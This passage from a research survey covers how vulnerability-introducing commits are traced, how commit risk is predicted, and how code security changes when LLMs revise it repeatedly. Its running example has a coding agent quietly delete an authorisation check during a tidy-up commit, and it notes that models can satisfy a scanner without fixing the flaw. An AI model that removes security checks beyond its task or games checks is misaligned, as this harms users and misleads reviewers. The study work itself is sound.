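More than one commit can meet this condition, because a flaw can be removed and later reintroduced. Alexopoulos and colleagues give the example of CVE-2017-18174, a memory error in the Linux kernel. It appeared in 2015, and about a year later a clean-up removed it, though nobody labelled the change as a security fix. Six months after that, a commit that added new functionality brought it back. *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing* (2025) draws on a dataset of 76 commits that reintroduced a vulnerability.

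### Tracers built for vulnerabilities

Bao and colleagues designed V-SZZ in 2022 to work out which released versions of a program a vulnerability affects. Instead of stopping at the last commit that touched a deleted line, V-SZZ runs blame again on the earlier form of the line, and so on, until it reaches the commit that first introduced it. If $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the commits that changed the line, from newest to oldest, then

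$$c_{\text{SZZ}} = c_1, \qquad c_{\text{V-SZZ}} = c_n.$$

V-SZZ's rule works when the flaw was in the line from the start and survived later edits, but it fails when the line was safe at first. For example, CVE-2014-2309 let a remote attacker exhaust a Linux machine's memory by creating unlimited network routes. Tanish and colleagues list five commits that changed the line responsible before the fix. The third caused the vulnerability by adding an option that exempted new routes from being counted. Plain SZZ picks a commit after that one, and V-SZZ picks one before it.

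V-SZZ can also stop too soon when code moves to another file. In 2016, a commit made pac4j, a Java login library, accept identity tokens with no signature. Two years later, a developer moved the code to a new file. Lu and colleagues found that both V-SZZ and LLM4SZZ stopped at the move, so anyone relying on either tool would have treated two years of vulnerable releases as safe.

Qi and colleagues' tool, D-SZZ, handles a fix that only adds code by identifying what the fix protects. It compares the fix with seven common kinds of security repair, such as adding a check or enlarging a buffer, and extracts the variables involved. It then finds the nearest earlier point in the function that mentions each variable, and moves forward through the old code to the next statement that uses it. Finally, it traces that statement back to its earliest commit.

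The researchers traced 783 vulnerabilities by hand to test it. Recent entries in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) supplied 557 of them, across 205 projects, and the rest came from the network analyser tcpdump and the text editor Vim. The researchers also used a set of Linux fixes whose messages name the commit at fault. Like LLM4SZZ, Vercation and LLMBisect use a language model to help find the cause.

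| F1 | NVD | tcpdump | Vim | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SZZ | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| V-SZZ | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Vercation | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| LLMBisect | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| D-SZZ | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

D-SZZ performs best on the three hand-traced sets, though only narrowly on the NVD set. It found 73% of the introducing commits there, but only 29% of the commits it returned were correct. LLMBisect's high score on Linux means little because the messages it read still contained the answer. The language-model tools ran on small models, so the comparison doesn't show what a strong agent could do.

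TraceVIC, from Tanish and colleagues, collects the history of each line a fix deletes and ranks the commits in it with a trained neural network, without assuming that the commit that introduced the vulnerability comes early or late. When a fix only adds lines, TraceVIC starts from up to three existing lines: the nearest meaningful ones above and below the addition, and the first line of the enclosing function. For CVE-2016-3135, a kernel vulnerability, the line above led to the commit that introduced it, but the line below did not.

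On the 755 kernel vulnerabilities, TraceVIC's first choice had an F1 of 0.73. AgenticSZZ and LLM4SZZ, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.70 and 0.69, and plain SZZ scored 0.58. TraceVIC's top three choices included 91% of the true causes. But the researchers had dropped another 440 cases because tracing produced no candidate commit. If those counted as failures, the recall of the first choice would fall from 72% to roughly 45%, assuming one cause per case. An agent that searches the whole history might have found the cause in some of the dropped cases.

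TraceVIC also ranked at least one correct commit in its top three for 78 of 79 vulnerabilities in four projects it was not trained on. Those cases came from V-SZZ's dataset, which contains only fixes that delete one to five lines, so the result doesn't show how well TraceVIC handles vulnerabilities caused by missing checks.

Neither new tool would find the agent's commit in the booking example. D-SZZ follows the variables in the restored check to `remove(booking)` and the function's first line, and from there to Ben's commit. TraceVIC starts from the same two lines, and the agent's commit is not in either line's history. Both tools look for an operation that was added without its check, which is the only recurring pattern Tanish and colleagues report from reading add-only fixes in the kernel. If models more often delete an existing check, a tracer tuned on human history will tend to identify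 the commit that added the protected code.

Small tracing errors matter less to someone who only needs to know which releases to patch, since neighbouring commits often appear in the same release. On Vim, D-SZZ's F1 rises from 0.76 for commits to 0.95 for versions. It is harder to get the whole list of affected versions right. When Chen and colleagues tested 12 tools on 1,128 vulnerabilities, none produced exactly the right list in more than 45% of cases. Official records are unreliable too. Bao and colleagues found wrong version information in the NVD for 99 of their 172 vulnerabilities, and the database has since corrected 16 entries that Qi and colleagues reported.

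### Replaying an attack

People who examine a commit history carefully can still disagree about which commit introduced a vulnerability. In VICBench, a human annotator and an agent named the same commit in only 71 of 100 cases, and a second person decided the other 29.

The strongest check on an attribution is to run the same attack on the code before the suspect commit ($S_p$), after it ($S_i$) and after the repair ($S_r$). If $A(S)$ is 1 when the attack succeeds on version $S$ and 0 when it fails, the attribution passes if

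$$A(S_p) = 0, \qquad A(S_i) = 1, \qquad A(S_r) = 0.$$

In the booking example, the attack is a request from Ben to cancel Ana's seat. It fails before the agent's commit, succeeds after it, and fails again after Ana's fix. If the suspected commit is instead Ben's from July, the request fails both before and after it, so his commit did not introduce the vulnerability.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this check in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* to build SecPRBench, a set of 265 real changes for testing AI reviewers. They started with more than 7,000 security records from nine large C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL, and narrowed them to 768 candidates, then to the final 265. For each case, a language-model agent traced the fix back to a suspect commit.

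The team then built the three versions. For the third, they applied the later repair to the suspect change, so years of unrelated edits would not affect the result. They reused a published attack where one existed and otherwise had an AI tool write one. Each run had to use the same input and command. A build failure, a timeout or an unrelated crash did not count as evidence. For memory errors, the failure also had to match the known cause of the vulnerability.

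In all, 217 cases passed mechanical checks, nearly always by replay, and people judged the other 48. People had to judge 12 of the 44 cases from V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, but only one of the 29 from OpenSSL.

Some flaws don't show up reliably in a test. In one Firefox case, two parts of the program could read and write the same text at once. A test ran the relevant code without an error, and the judges relied on comparing the source with the fix. In a FreeType case, the program read outside the valid part of a font's data, but old versions reserved more memory than they needed, so the memory checker reported nothing.

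Seven of the 48 were failed repairs, where the attack succeeds both before and after the suspect change. In SQLite, a developer added a size check to stop the program from reading past the end of a ZIP file, but used 30 bytes where the format required 46. A reviewer should have seen that the flaw remained, even though the change didn't introduce it. Yang and colleagues kept such cases only when the source code tied the remaining flaw directly to the attempted repair.

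Replay finds the commit that made an attack possible, but that commit may only have exposed an older fault. Yang and colleagues accept such commits because they ask whether the change made the flaw reachable. Tanish and colleagues exclude them, so the two teams could give different answers for the same vulnerability. Replay also requires old code that still builds and an attack that works, which probably favours crashes over subtler failures such as a missing authorisation check.

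### Which commits contribute to vulnerabilities

In *When a Patch Goes Bad*, Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues (2013) manually traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to 124 contributing commits over 17 years. On average, these commits changed more than twice as much code as other commits. A commit was also twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability if its author was new to the code.

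The second finding may be relevant to coding agents, which often start each task with no memory of the code. But newness in Apache may have reflected several things, such as inexperience with C or not knowing whom to ask, and not all of them apply to an agent. The study also covers only one project.

Timing, workload and the type of work also seem to matter. *When Are OSS Developers More Likely to Introduce Vulnerable Code Changes?* examined 60 vulnerable changes to Android and found that developers made more of them before a release than after one. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that most contributions to vulnerabilities came from developers with a high workload, often during maintenance. The agent was also doing maintenance when it deleted the club's authorisation check.

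### How long vulnerabilities survive

Alexopoulos and colleagues measured how long vulnerabilities stayed in the code of 11 open-source projects. They linked 5,914 vulnerabilities to their fixes and counted the time from the first contributing commit to the last fixing commit.

| Days in the code | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 758 | 585 |
| Firefox | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 | 1,364 |
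| OpenSSL | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| tcpdump | 3,169 | 3,236 |
| All vulnerabilities | 1,501 | 1,078 |

They had reliable origins for only 1,171 of these vulnerabilities and estimated the rest. A blame-based rule from earlier work picked the right commit only about 40% of the time, so they averaged the dates of all the blamed commits, giving more weight to those blame returned more often. On the cases with known origins, this overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Errors for individual vulnerabilities were far larger, with a standard deviation of more than 900 days, but they mostly cancelled out in groups of 20 or more.

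Vulnerability lifetimes did not differ significantly between types within a project, but they grew over time. Among kernel vulnerabilities with known origins, the average age at repair rose by about 155 days a year between 2011 and 2020, in step with the age of the code.

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, which makes it possible to estimate how many vulnerabilities should have come to light by a given age. With a mean lifetime of $\mu$ days, the share fixed within $t$ days is

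$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-t/\mu}.$$

For the whole dataset, with $\mu = 1{,}501$, an estimated 22% or so of vulnerabilities are fixed within a year, compared with about 38% for Chromium and 19% for the Linux kernel. These shares are probably too high, because the data contain only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually fixed.

Recent edits can therefore look several times safer than they are. Suppose agents and people introduce vulnerabilities at the same rate, and an analyst compares six-month-old agent commits with five-year-old human ones. By the formula, developers would have fixed about 11% of the agents' vulnerabilities and 70% of the human ones, so the human commits would appear about six times as dangerous. Most vulnerabilities introduced by agents have probably not been traced yet.

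The size of this effect depends on how quickly people find flaws today, but these lifetimes come from a study published in 2022. AI tools that search for vulnerabilities may have shortened the lifetimes since then. The tools may also have changed the pattern of discovery, because a team that scans its whole repository with a new model can find five-year-old and five-day-old flaws at the same time. Where that happens, the formula exaggerates the advantage of recent code.

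## Which changes go wrong, and how often fixes do

Tracing starts from a fix, so it doesn't help with a new commit whose flaws nobody has found yet. To judge such a commit, researchers look for features that earlier fix-inducing commits shared. Among human developers, large changes and changes spread over many files are the most reliable warning signs, while the evidence on the author's experience is mixed. Fixes often cause new defects themselves, with estimates ranging from about 7% to 45% of fixes, partly because researchers count differently.

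### Size and spread

Mockus and Weiss built an early risk model in *Predicting Risk of Software Changes* (2000), using the history of 5ESS, the software for a telephone exchange. A change was more likely to cause a failure if it added more lines, touched more subsystems or consisted of more separate edits. Changes by experienced programmers failed less often.

In *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes*, Purushothaman and Perry (2005) studied the same software because an industry expert had claimed that half of all one-line changes are wrong. They examined 72,258 changes to files in one subsystem and counted a change as faulty if a later bug fix altered the same lines. They describe this method in an earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*. Fewer than 4% of one-line changes were faulty, compared with about half of the changes of more than 500 lines.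 The largest changes were about 12 times as likely to be faulty but more than 500 times as long, so the one-line changes had a higher risk per line.

They also found no evidence that deleting fewer than ten lines caused faults. This is probably an artefact of the method, because a later fix cannot alter a line that no longer exists. The method would also miss the harm done by the coding agent that deleted the club's authorisation check.

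Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, covered more than 250,000 changes in six open-source and five commercial projects. They measured 14 features of each change. One of these, entropy, describes how evenly a change is spread over the files it touches:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of files and $p_k$ is the share of modified lines in file $k$. A change that modifies 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files has an entropy of 0.92. If the same 60 lines are split 58, 1 and 1, the entropy is 0.15.

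The number of files changed predicted defects more consistently than entropy did. Changing more files raised the risk in both kinds of project, as did changing larger files and making changes that were large relative to the files. The number of subsystems mattered in some projects. In Bugzilla, the odds of a defect roughly doubled with each one-unit increase in the logarithm of that number.

### Focus, experience and interference

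Tufano, Bavota and colleagues asked whether developers make more mistakes when they are less likely to understand the code (*An Empirical Study on Developer Related Factors Characterizing Fix-Inducing Commits*, 2015). They used SZZ to label commits in five Java projects, found that about 14% were fix-inducing, and compared these with the rest on several measures.

The two measures of focus are how far apart the changed files are in the project's folder tree and how similar their wording is. The main measure of experience is how similar the changed files are to everything the developer has edited before. Interfering changes are edits that other people made to a file since the developer last worked on it.

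The researchers report the size of each difference as Cliff's delta. If $X$ is the value for a random fix-inducing commit and $Y$ the value for a random clean one, then

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y).$$

If there are no ties, a delta of 0.4 means the fix-inducing commit has the higher value in 70% of pairs. The table doesn't reflect the sign of delta, but the averages for Ant, a build tool, show the direction.

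| Measure | Ant, fix-inducing | Ant, clean | Delta over the five projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 4.68 | 2.88 | 0.32 to 0.46 |
| Distance between files | 3.20 | 1.92 | 0.16 to 0.40 |
| Similarity of wording | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
| Experience with the files | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.31 |
| Interfering changes | 5.34 | 2.70 | 0.09 to 0.21 |

Fix-inducing commits were less focused than other commits, and in four of the five projects this remained true when the researchers excluded single-file commits. Interfering changes had only a small effect.

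Developers who made fix-inducing commits knew the files better than the developers who made other commits, which is the opposite of what the researchers expected. They also tended to make larger changes to files they knew well, so they were probably doing harder work. Comparing one measure at a time can't show whether experience helps when changes are equally difficult.

Kamei and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by putting several features into one model, but the results were still mixed. More experience raised the risk in three of their 11 projects, lowered it in three and made no clear difference in the other five. *An Exploratory Study of Bug-Introducing Changes* (2023) also found that the engineering practices surrounding such changes depend on one another, and left causes to later work.

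The recent history of the code is more useful. *Predicting fault incidence using software change history* (2000) reports that measures of past changes generally predict faults better than measures of the code itself. In *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors*, Nagappan, Zeller and colleagues (2010) looked for periods in which developers repeatedly changed the same part of Windows Vista. These bursts identified defect-prone components with precision and recall well above 90%, far better than anyone has managed for single commits, though a component is a much larger target. The pattern may also depend on how a team works. In the open-source projects that Kamei and colleagues studied, changes to recently edited files were riskier, while in two of the commercial projects they were safer.

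### From features to a risk score

A change-level risk model combines such features into one score for each commit. Researchers call this just-in-time defect prediction, because the score is available as soon as the developer submits the change. Kamei and colleagues used logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

The $x$ values are the commit's features, and the weights $\beta$ come from fitting the model to past commits, usually labeled by SZZ. A one-unit increase in a feature multiplies the odds of a defect by $e^{\beta}$, the feature's odds ratio.

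Suppose the club has a model with these invented weights, where $a$ is the number of lines added, $n$ is the number of files, and $f$ is 1 if the commit fixes a bug:

$$z = -3 + 0.4\log_2(1+a) + 0.5\log_2 n + 0.6f$$

Ben fixes a bug by adding 63 lines across four files. His commit has $z = -3 + 2.4 + 1 + 0.6 = 1$, which gives $p = 0.73$. The agent's "Simplify booking code" commit deletes the authorisation check and adds, say, three lines to one file. It has $z = -2.2$ and $p = 0.10$. A reviewer who followed the scores would read Ben's fix first and might never get to the agent's commit.

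These scores may be higher than the true probabilities. Kamei and colleagues randomly discarded clean changes so that their model trained on equal numbers of fix-inducing and clean ones. In their open-source projects, only about 20% of changes were fix-inducing, so the true odds there would be about a quarter of the model's odds. If the club's model had the same bias, Ben's 0.73 would mean a risk of about 40%, and a cut-off of 0.5 would flag every change with above-average risk.

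Their model found 64% of the fix-inducing changes, and 34% of the changes it flagged were fix-inducing. Its average accuracy was 68%, whereas calling every change clean in the open-source projects would have been right about 80% of the time but caught nothing. An average open-source project had 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 were fix-inducing. The model would flag 3.4 changes a day, of which 1.3 would be fix-inducing.

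How many fix-inducing changes reviewers find depends heavily on how they use the scores. When Kamei and colleagues ranked changes by $p$, a reviewer with time to read 20% of all modified lines would have found only 5% of fix-inducing changes in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones. Picking changes at random would have found 20%. The riskiest changes tend to be the longest, so a few of them use up the available time. The researchers then trained a model to predict defects per modified line, and the shares rose to 28% and 43%.

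Many newer models also analyse the text of the code, but simple models are still competitive. *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025) includes LApredict, a logistic model that uses only the number of lines added, among six leading recent techniques. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at the streaming service Prime Video, used features of the diff and no data about the developer.

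Most of these models treat all defects as equally serious. In *Studying high impact fix-inducing changes*, Misirli, Shihab and Kamei (2015) tried to predict which changes would take the most work to repair. Their models identified 56% to 77% of these changes, with a false alarm rate of 16%. The best indicators were the number of lines added, developers involved and earlier modifications to the files.

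The amount of repair work is a poor measure of how dangerous a vulnerability is, however, since Ana restored the club's authorisation check with a single line. The measure also depends on whether commits are correctly labelled as fixes. The researchers' main example of a high-impact change is a renaming in Perl, followed more than four years later by a 329-line "fix". The later commit's message describes a reorganisation of variables and mentions "some fixup", so the commit may not have repaired a bug.

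### How often a fix goes wrong

In four of the six open-source projects that Kamei and colleagues studied, a change was riskier if it was meant to fix a defect. Mockus and Weiss had found fixes safer than new development, but mainly because fixes are smaller. The two findings are compatible, since a fix can be riskier than another change of the same size and still be safer than a large new feature.

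*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) measured how often fixes were incorrect, using samples of fixes to released versions of Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. It counted a fix as incorrect only if it had affected users. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about the study, quotes a lower estimate of the rate by the software researcher Capers Jones.

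| Source | Fixes that went wrong | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | About 7%, and over 20% in some complex, badly structured programs | The repair contained a new defect |
| Yin and colleagues | 14.8% to 24.4% | The fix was incorrect and affected users |
| Purushothaman and Perry | Nearly 40% | A later fix changed the same lines |
| Śliwerski and colleagues, Mozilla | 45.2% | SZZ traced a later fix to it |

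The two highest rates come from tracing lines, which probably overstates the problem. When developers repair the same line twice, the second fix may address a defect that predates the first. Purushothaman and Perry acknowledged this possibility but set it aside after looking at sample data. Their 40% also seems to come only from lines that somebody changed again. If so, it leaves out fixes that nobody touched afterwards, and the rate for all fixes would be lower.

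Yin and colleagues' range is the best guide to failures that users notice, at least in operating systems. It is a minimum, because some incorrect fixes had presumably not been discovered. The type of bug made a large difference, and developers got 39% of fixes wrong when the bug involved several processes running at once.

The researchers partly blame unfamiliarity with the code, noting that 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never touched the files before. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of correct fixes made by such newcomers, because if that share were also 27%, unfamiliarity would not have mattered.

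### When one fix leads to another

The closest human precedent for a model that keeps revising its own code is a run of fixes in which each one breaks something new. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019) write such a chain as

$$b_1 \rightarrow c_1 \rightarrow b_2 \rightarrow c_2 \rightarrow b_3$$

where commit $c_1$ fixes bug $b_1$ but introduces $b_2$, and so on. They collected 1,579 regressions in the Linux kernel and linked them to 2,630 commits. Bug reports often named the commit that fixed or caused the regression. Where the cause was missing, the researchers used SZZ, so some links may be wrong.

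One of their chains began when a commit meant to work around firmware failures made Linux crash on some Intel graphics chipsets. The fix stopped the crash but got the size of a memory table wrong on another chipset. Fixing that caused a third bug. The driver's main developer wrote of wanting to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". The last fix came 290 days after the first report.

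Bugs in chains took about 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated regressions. The time per bug in a chain is the chain's total duration divided by its number of bugs, so it includes time when nobody had yet noticed the next bug. Most chains (83%) affected a single kernel subsystem, but 68% spanned several versions of Linux.

A little arithmetic shows why long chains are a concern. If each fix independently has a probability $q$ of going wrong, the chance that at least one of $n$ fixes does so is

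$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

At Yin and colleagues' lowest rate, $q = 0.148$, the chance that at least one of ten fixes is faulty is about 80% if failures are independent. This is not a forecast for ten revisions by a model, because the rate comes from human fixes to operating systems and the failures in a real chain are unlikely to be independent.

Human regression chains also differ from LLM revision chains in what triggers the next change. In Linux, a chain grows when somebody notices the new bug and fixes it, whereas a model revises its code whenever it gets another instruction or a failed test, whether or not its last edit did damage. A vulnerability that breaks no test and causes users no noticeable trouble can therefore pass through many revisions without prompting a fix.

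### Applying the predictors to models

Researchers can measure the size and spread of a model's edits as they do for people. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, 41 sampled commits by the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, while 58 human commits in the same projects added a median of 28. *Agent or Human?* (2026) compared several agents with people working in the same repositories in the same period and found fairly small differences in the code. Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot changed more lines per file than people did, while the coding tool Cursor showed no clear difference.

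If commit size affects risk for agents as it does for people, agents' larger commits should need more fixes. A direct test would score agent commits with a change-level risk model and compare the scores with later fixes, but nobody seems to have published one. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) provides the nearest evidence. It used automated checks to look for quality problems in agents' bug fixes and found that some agents introduced more problems than others, largely because they submitted more pull requests and changed more code. This does not establish that larger commits need more fixes, because automated checks will naturally report more problems in a longer diff, even if nothing in it ever needs fixing.

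Size may also mean something different when a model makes the change. A person who renames a function in forty files can lose track halfway through, whereas an agent can search for every use and run the tests. But an agent's squashed commit may hide hours of failed attempts that its size does not reflect. Both points are conjecture. The merged commits are also a filtered sample, because larger agent changes are merged less often, according to work cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026).

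Focus is just as easy to measure, but the usual scores compare whole files. The agent's booking commit touched only one file, so it would count as perfectly focused even though it combined a tidy-up with the removal of a security check. Researchers often identify fixes by keywords in the commit message, which makes it harder to compare agents' fixes with people's. *Agent or Human?* found that agents and people differ most in message length, and a longer message is more likely to contain a keyword.

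Experience has no plain counterpart. Kamei and colleagues counted a developer's earlier changes, but for an agent that count could be zero, because each session starts afresh, or many thousands, because copies of the same model have worked on the project before. A more promising substitute is what the model read before it made the edit. Tufano and colleagues' measure suggests one way to calculate it:

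$$E = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \mathrm{sim}(f, B)$$

For a person, $F$ is the set of changed files, $B$ is all the code the person has edited before, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar the wording of the two is. For a model, $B$ could be everything it read in the session, but $E$ would then nearly always be high, because an agent normally reads a file before editing it. It would probably be more informative to let $F$ be the files that call or depend on the edited code, and to check how many of them the agent opened. This requires the agent's session logs, because version histories do not record what anyone read.

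No published evidence shows that a measure of how much an agent reads predicts defects. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) gives agents a project's commit history to help them find the code responsible for a reported bug, which is one way experience helps a person. This does not necessarily make the agents' edits safer. A measure of reading would also have the same weakness as a measure of human experience, since an agent may read more because its task is harder.

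Interfering changes also need a new definition for agents. An agent has no old memory of a file to mislead it, but its knowledge can go out of date during a long run if somebody merges a change to a file it has already read. Researchers could count those changes, though the effect of interfering changes was small even for people.

A file's history is the predictor most likely to carry over to code written by agents. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed such code and found that a file's size and recent history predicted later modification better than its author did. Most of the other predictors lack evidence from agents' code. But developers modify files for many reasons, so predicting where code will change only suggests where it will fail.

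Anyone who wants to use a risk model on agent commits will probably have to retrain it. Such models lose accuracy over time even on human code, according to research cited in *KG-Commit* (2026). A further obstacle is getting reliable labels for vulnerability-introducing commits, which *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) names as a key challenge. Because most agent commits are recent, a model trained on today's labels could also learn to treat an agent's authorship as a sign of safety.

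## What happens to security when a model revises code repeatedly

In experiments, researchers can have a model revise a program ten times and check the code after every revision. This avoids the long wait for somebody to find a flaw, and differences in the age of commits no longer distort the comparison. The code became less safe in some experiments and safer in others. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the condition of the starting code, the request behind each revision and how researchers counted flaws. Most of the models tested are now old.

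### A simple accounting model

Suppose each revision removes a share $r$ of the vulnerabilities in a program and adds $i$ new ones on average. If $V(t)$ is the expected number after $t$ revisions, then

$$V(t+1) = (1-r)\,V(t) + i.$$

Say the club's program starts with two vulnerabilities, and each revision removes 10% of them and adds 0.5. The first revision removes 0.2 and adds 0.5, which leaves 2.3. After five revisions the count is about 3.2. It keeps rising towards $i/r = 5$, the point at which a revision removes as many vulnerabilities as it adds. The general solution is

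$$V(t) = \frac{i}{r} + \left(V(0) - \frac{i}{r}\right)(1-r)^t.$$

If the program had started with eight vulnerabilities, the same rates would have reduced the number towards five. The same kind of editing can therefore improve bad code and damage good code, and code with no vulnerabilities can only get worse.

To estimate $r$ and $i$, an experiment must report three numbers for each revision: the vulnerabilities present beforehand, how many of those the revision removed ($R_t$), and how many it added ($A_t$). Over $n$ revisions, the estimates are

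$$\hat{r} = \frac{\sum_t R_t}{\sum_t V(t-1)}, \qquad \hat{i} = \frac{\sum_t A_t}{n}.$$

Researchers can't tell from totals alone which vulnerabilities a revision fixed or introduced. A program with four vulnerabilities before and after a revision may have the same four or four new ones. Researchers have to match each flaw from one version to the next, which is hard when the model has moved or rewritten the code around it. They also have to check that the program still works, because a model can remove vulnerabilities by deleting the whole feature that contains them.

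Constant rates are only a convenient assumption. The model probably fixes the easiest flaws first, so $r$ should fall as the harder ones remain. $i$ may rise as the code grows, and it may also depend on the task in each round. In some experiments, a chain ends once the code passes every check, so the later rounds contain mostly difficult programs.

### Chains that got worse

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed started with ten pieces of C and Java code for security-sensitive jobs, such as hashing passwords and checking login tokens. Scanners and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in them. OpenAI's GPT-4o then revised each piece ten times under each of four kinds of prompt, working from its previous output, and nobody corrected the code between rounds. The 400 resulting versions contained 387 distinct vulnerabilities.

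| Request | Vulnerabilities | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Run faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve" the code | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

The best-known result is a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds of revision, but it is hard to interpret. The figure appears in the abstract but not in the results. The starting code had no known vulnerabilities, so the increase must be relative to some other baseline, perhaps the first round.

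The average version had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. If each of the 387 vulnerabilities was counted only once, GPT-4o added about one per revision. Roughly 250 remained at the end of the 40 chains, so it had removed about 140, or around 9% of the live vulnerabilities per revision. At those rates, the count would level off near 11. The researchers describe an acceleration in later rounds, but growth in their averages slowed, which is consistent with the accounting model.

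The researchers looked for vulnerabilities with three scanners, which search code for known dangerous patterns without running it. They used Clang Static Analyzer for the C code, SpotBugs for the Java code, and CodeQL, which can handle both. People also reviewed the code by hand, which can find flaws that no scanner has a rule for. The researchers say they recorded whether the code worked, but they give no results for this, so some of the later versions may not have worked at all. They also did not adjust the vulnerability counts for code length, although a program with ten new features has more places for a flaw.

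*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* reports a similar experiment on 24 small Python and Java programs, again with GPT-4o, four kinds of prompt and ten rounds. In 43.7% of the 96 chains, the scanner Semgrep found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start. The rate was 52.8% for prompts to add features, 44.5% for vague requests and 38.2% for prompts to improve performance. Even with prompts to strengthen security, 28.6% of chains ended with more vulnerabilities. The rates by prompt are best taken as approximate, because they average 41% instead of 43.7% and none corresponds to a whole number of chains out of 24.

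A rate like this counts the chains that got worse but not those that got better. That omission matters in the same researchers' tests of three other models, each on 96 chains. This time they counted only critical and high-severity findings.

| Model | Chains that got worse | Average change in findings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 10.5% | +0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2% | −0.13 |

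For two of the three models, the average number of serious findings per program was no higher at the end than at the start. GPT-4o's 43.7% includes minor findings, so it can't be compared with these rates to measure how much the newer models had improved.

### A loop that got better

Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, found that repeated revision made code safer. They gave five open models 1,404 programming tasks in eight languages and scanned each program. They then showed the model all its earlier attempts with the scanner's warnings and asked for small changes that would remove the weaknesses. Over three rounds, the average share of programs that passed the scan rose from 70.7% to 79.4%. About two thirds of the gain came in the first round.

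The researchers reported repairs and new damage separately. For $N$ programs,

$$\text{Repair} = \frac{\text{insecure} \rightarrow \text{secure}}{N}, \qquad \text{Regression} = \frac{\text{secure} \rightarrow \text{insecure}}{N},$$

and the net gain is the first minus the second. This is close to what the accounting model needs, except that it records whether a program has any flaw, not how many.

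In the first round, the best model, Qwen2.5-Coder, repaired nearly 8% of all programs and introduced vulnerabilities into fewer than 1%. Since 27% had been insecure at the start, it repaired almost three in ten insecure programs, while about one in a hundred secure programs became insecure. At those rates, about 11% of programs would have been insecure after three rounds. The actual figure was 15.5%, because later rounds repaired fewer programs and introduced vulnerabilities into slightly more. In the accounting model, another round is worthwhile only while $rV(t)$ exceeds $i$. Datta and colleagues similarly recommend one round by default, and more only for programs that are still insecure.

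Their result is weak evidence of security because the same scanner produced the warnings and scored the code. A model can clear a warning by removing the pattern the scanner detects without removing the vulnerability. The researchers also did not test whether the programs worked. They counted any answer that was not complete code as insecure, so a few of the apparent repairs may just be cases where a model replaced an explanation or a fragment with a full program.

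### Why the results disagree

The three experiments differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Starting code | Request | Feedback between rounds | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shukla and colleagues | No known vulnerabilities | Speed, features, security or "improve" | None | Three scanners and people |
| *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, GPT-4o chains | Defences already in place | Much the same four | None | Semgrep |
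| Datta and colleagues | 29% insecure | Remove the weaknesses found | Scanner warnings | The same scanner |

Differences in the starting code alone could reverse the result. Shukla and colleagues started with code that had no vulnerabilities, so GPT-4o could remove only those it had added itself. With security prompts, 27% of revisions left the code safer than the revision before, though the chains of revisions still ended with less secure code than they began with. Datta and colleagues, by contrast, gave their models hundreds of insecure programs to work on from the first round.

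In Shukla and colleagues' experiment, feature requests led to four times as many vulnerabilities as security requests, with the same model, starting code and scanners. This is the clearest evidence on how the type of request affects security. Adding a feature means writing new code, whereas a targeted repair may change only a line or two.

Specific feedback helps keep a repair small. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) reports that repeated repair often made progress when the feedback gave a flaw's concrete location. When the feedback was vague, edits spread across files, and the model spent later rounds undoing their side effects. A companion study, *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026), found the clearest gains in single files and less stable results in whole projects.

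How researchers count security problems can affect their results as much as the model's behavior does. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied Terraform files, which describe a company's cloud servers, storage and permissions. A scanner checked the files against security rules, such as a requirement to encrypt stored data, and sent failures back to the model for up to five rounds. The researchers counted a regression when a check passed before a revision and failed after it.

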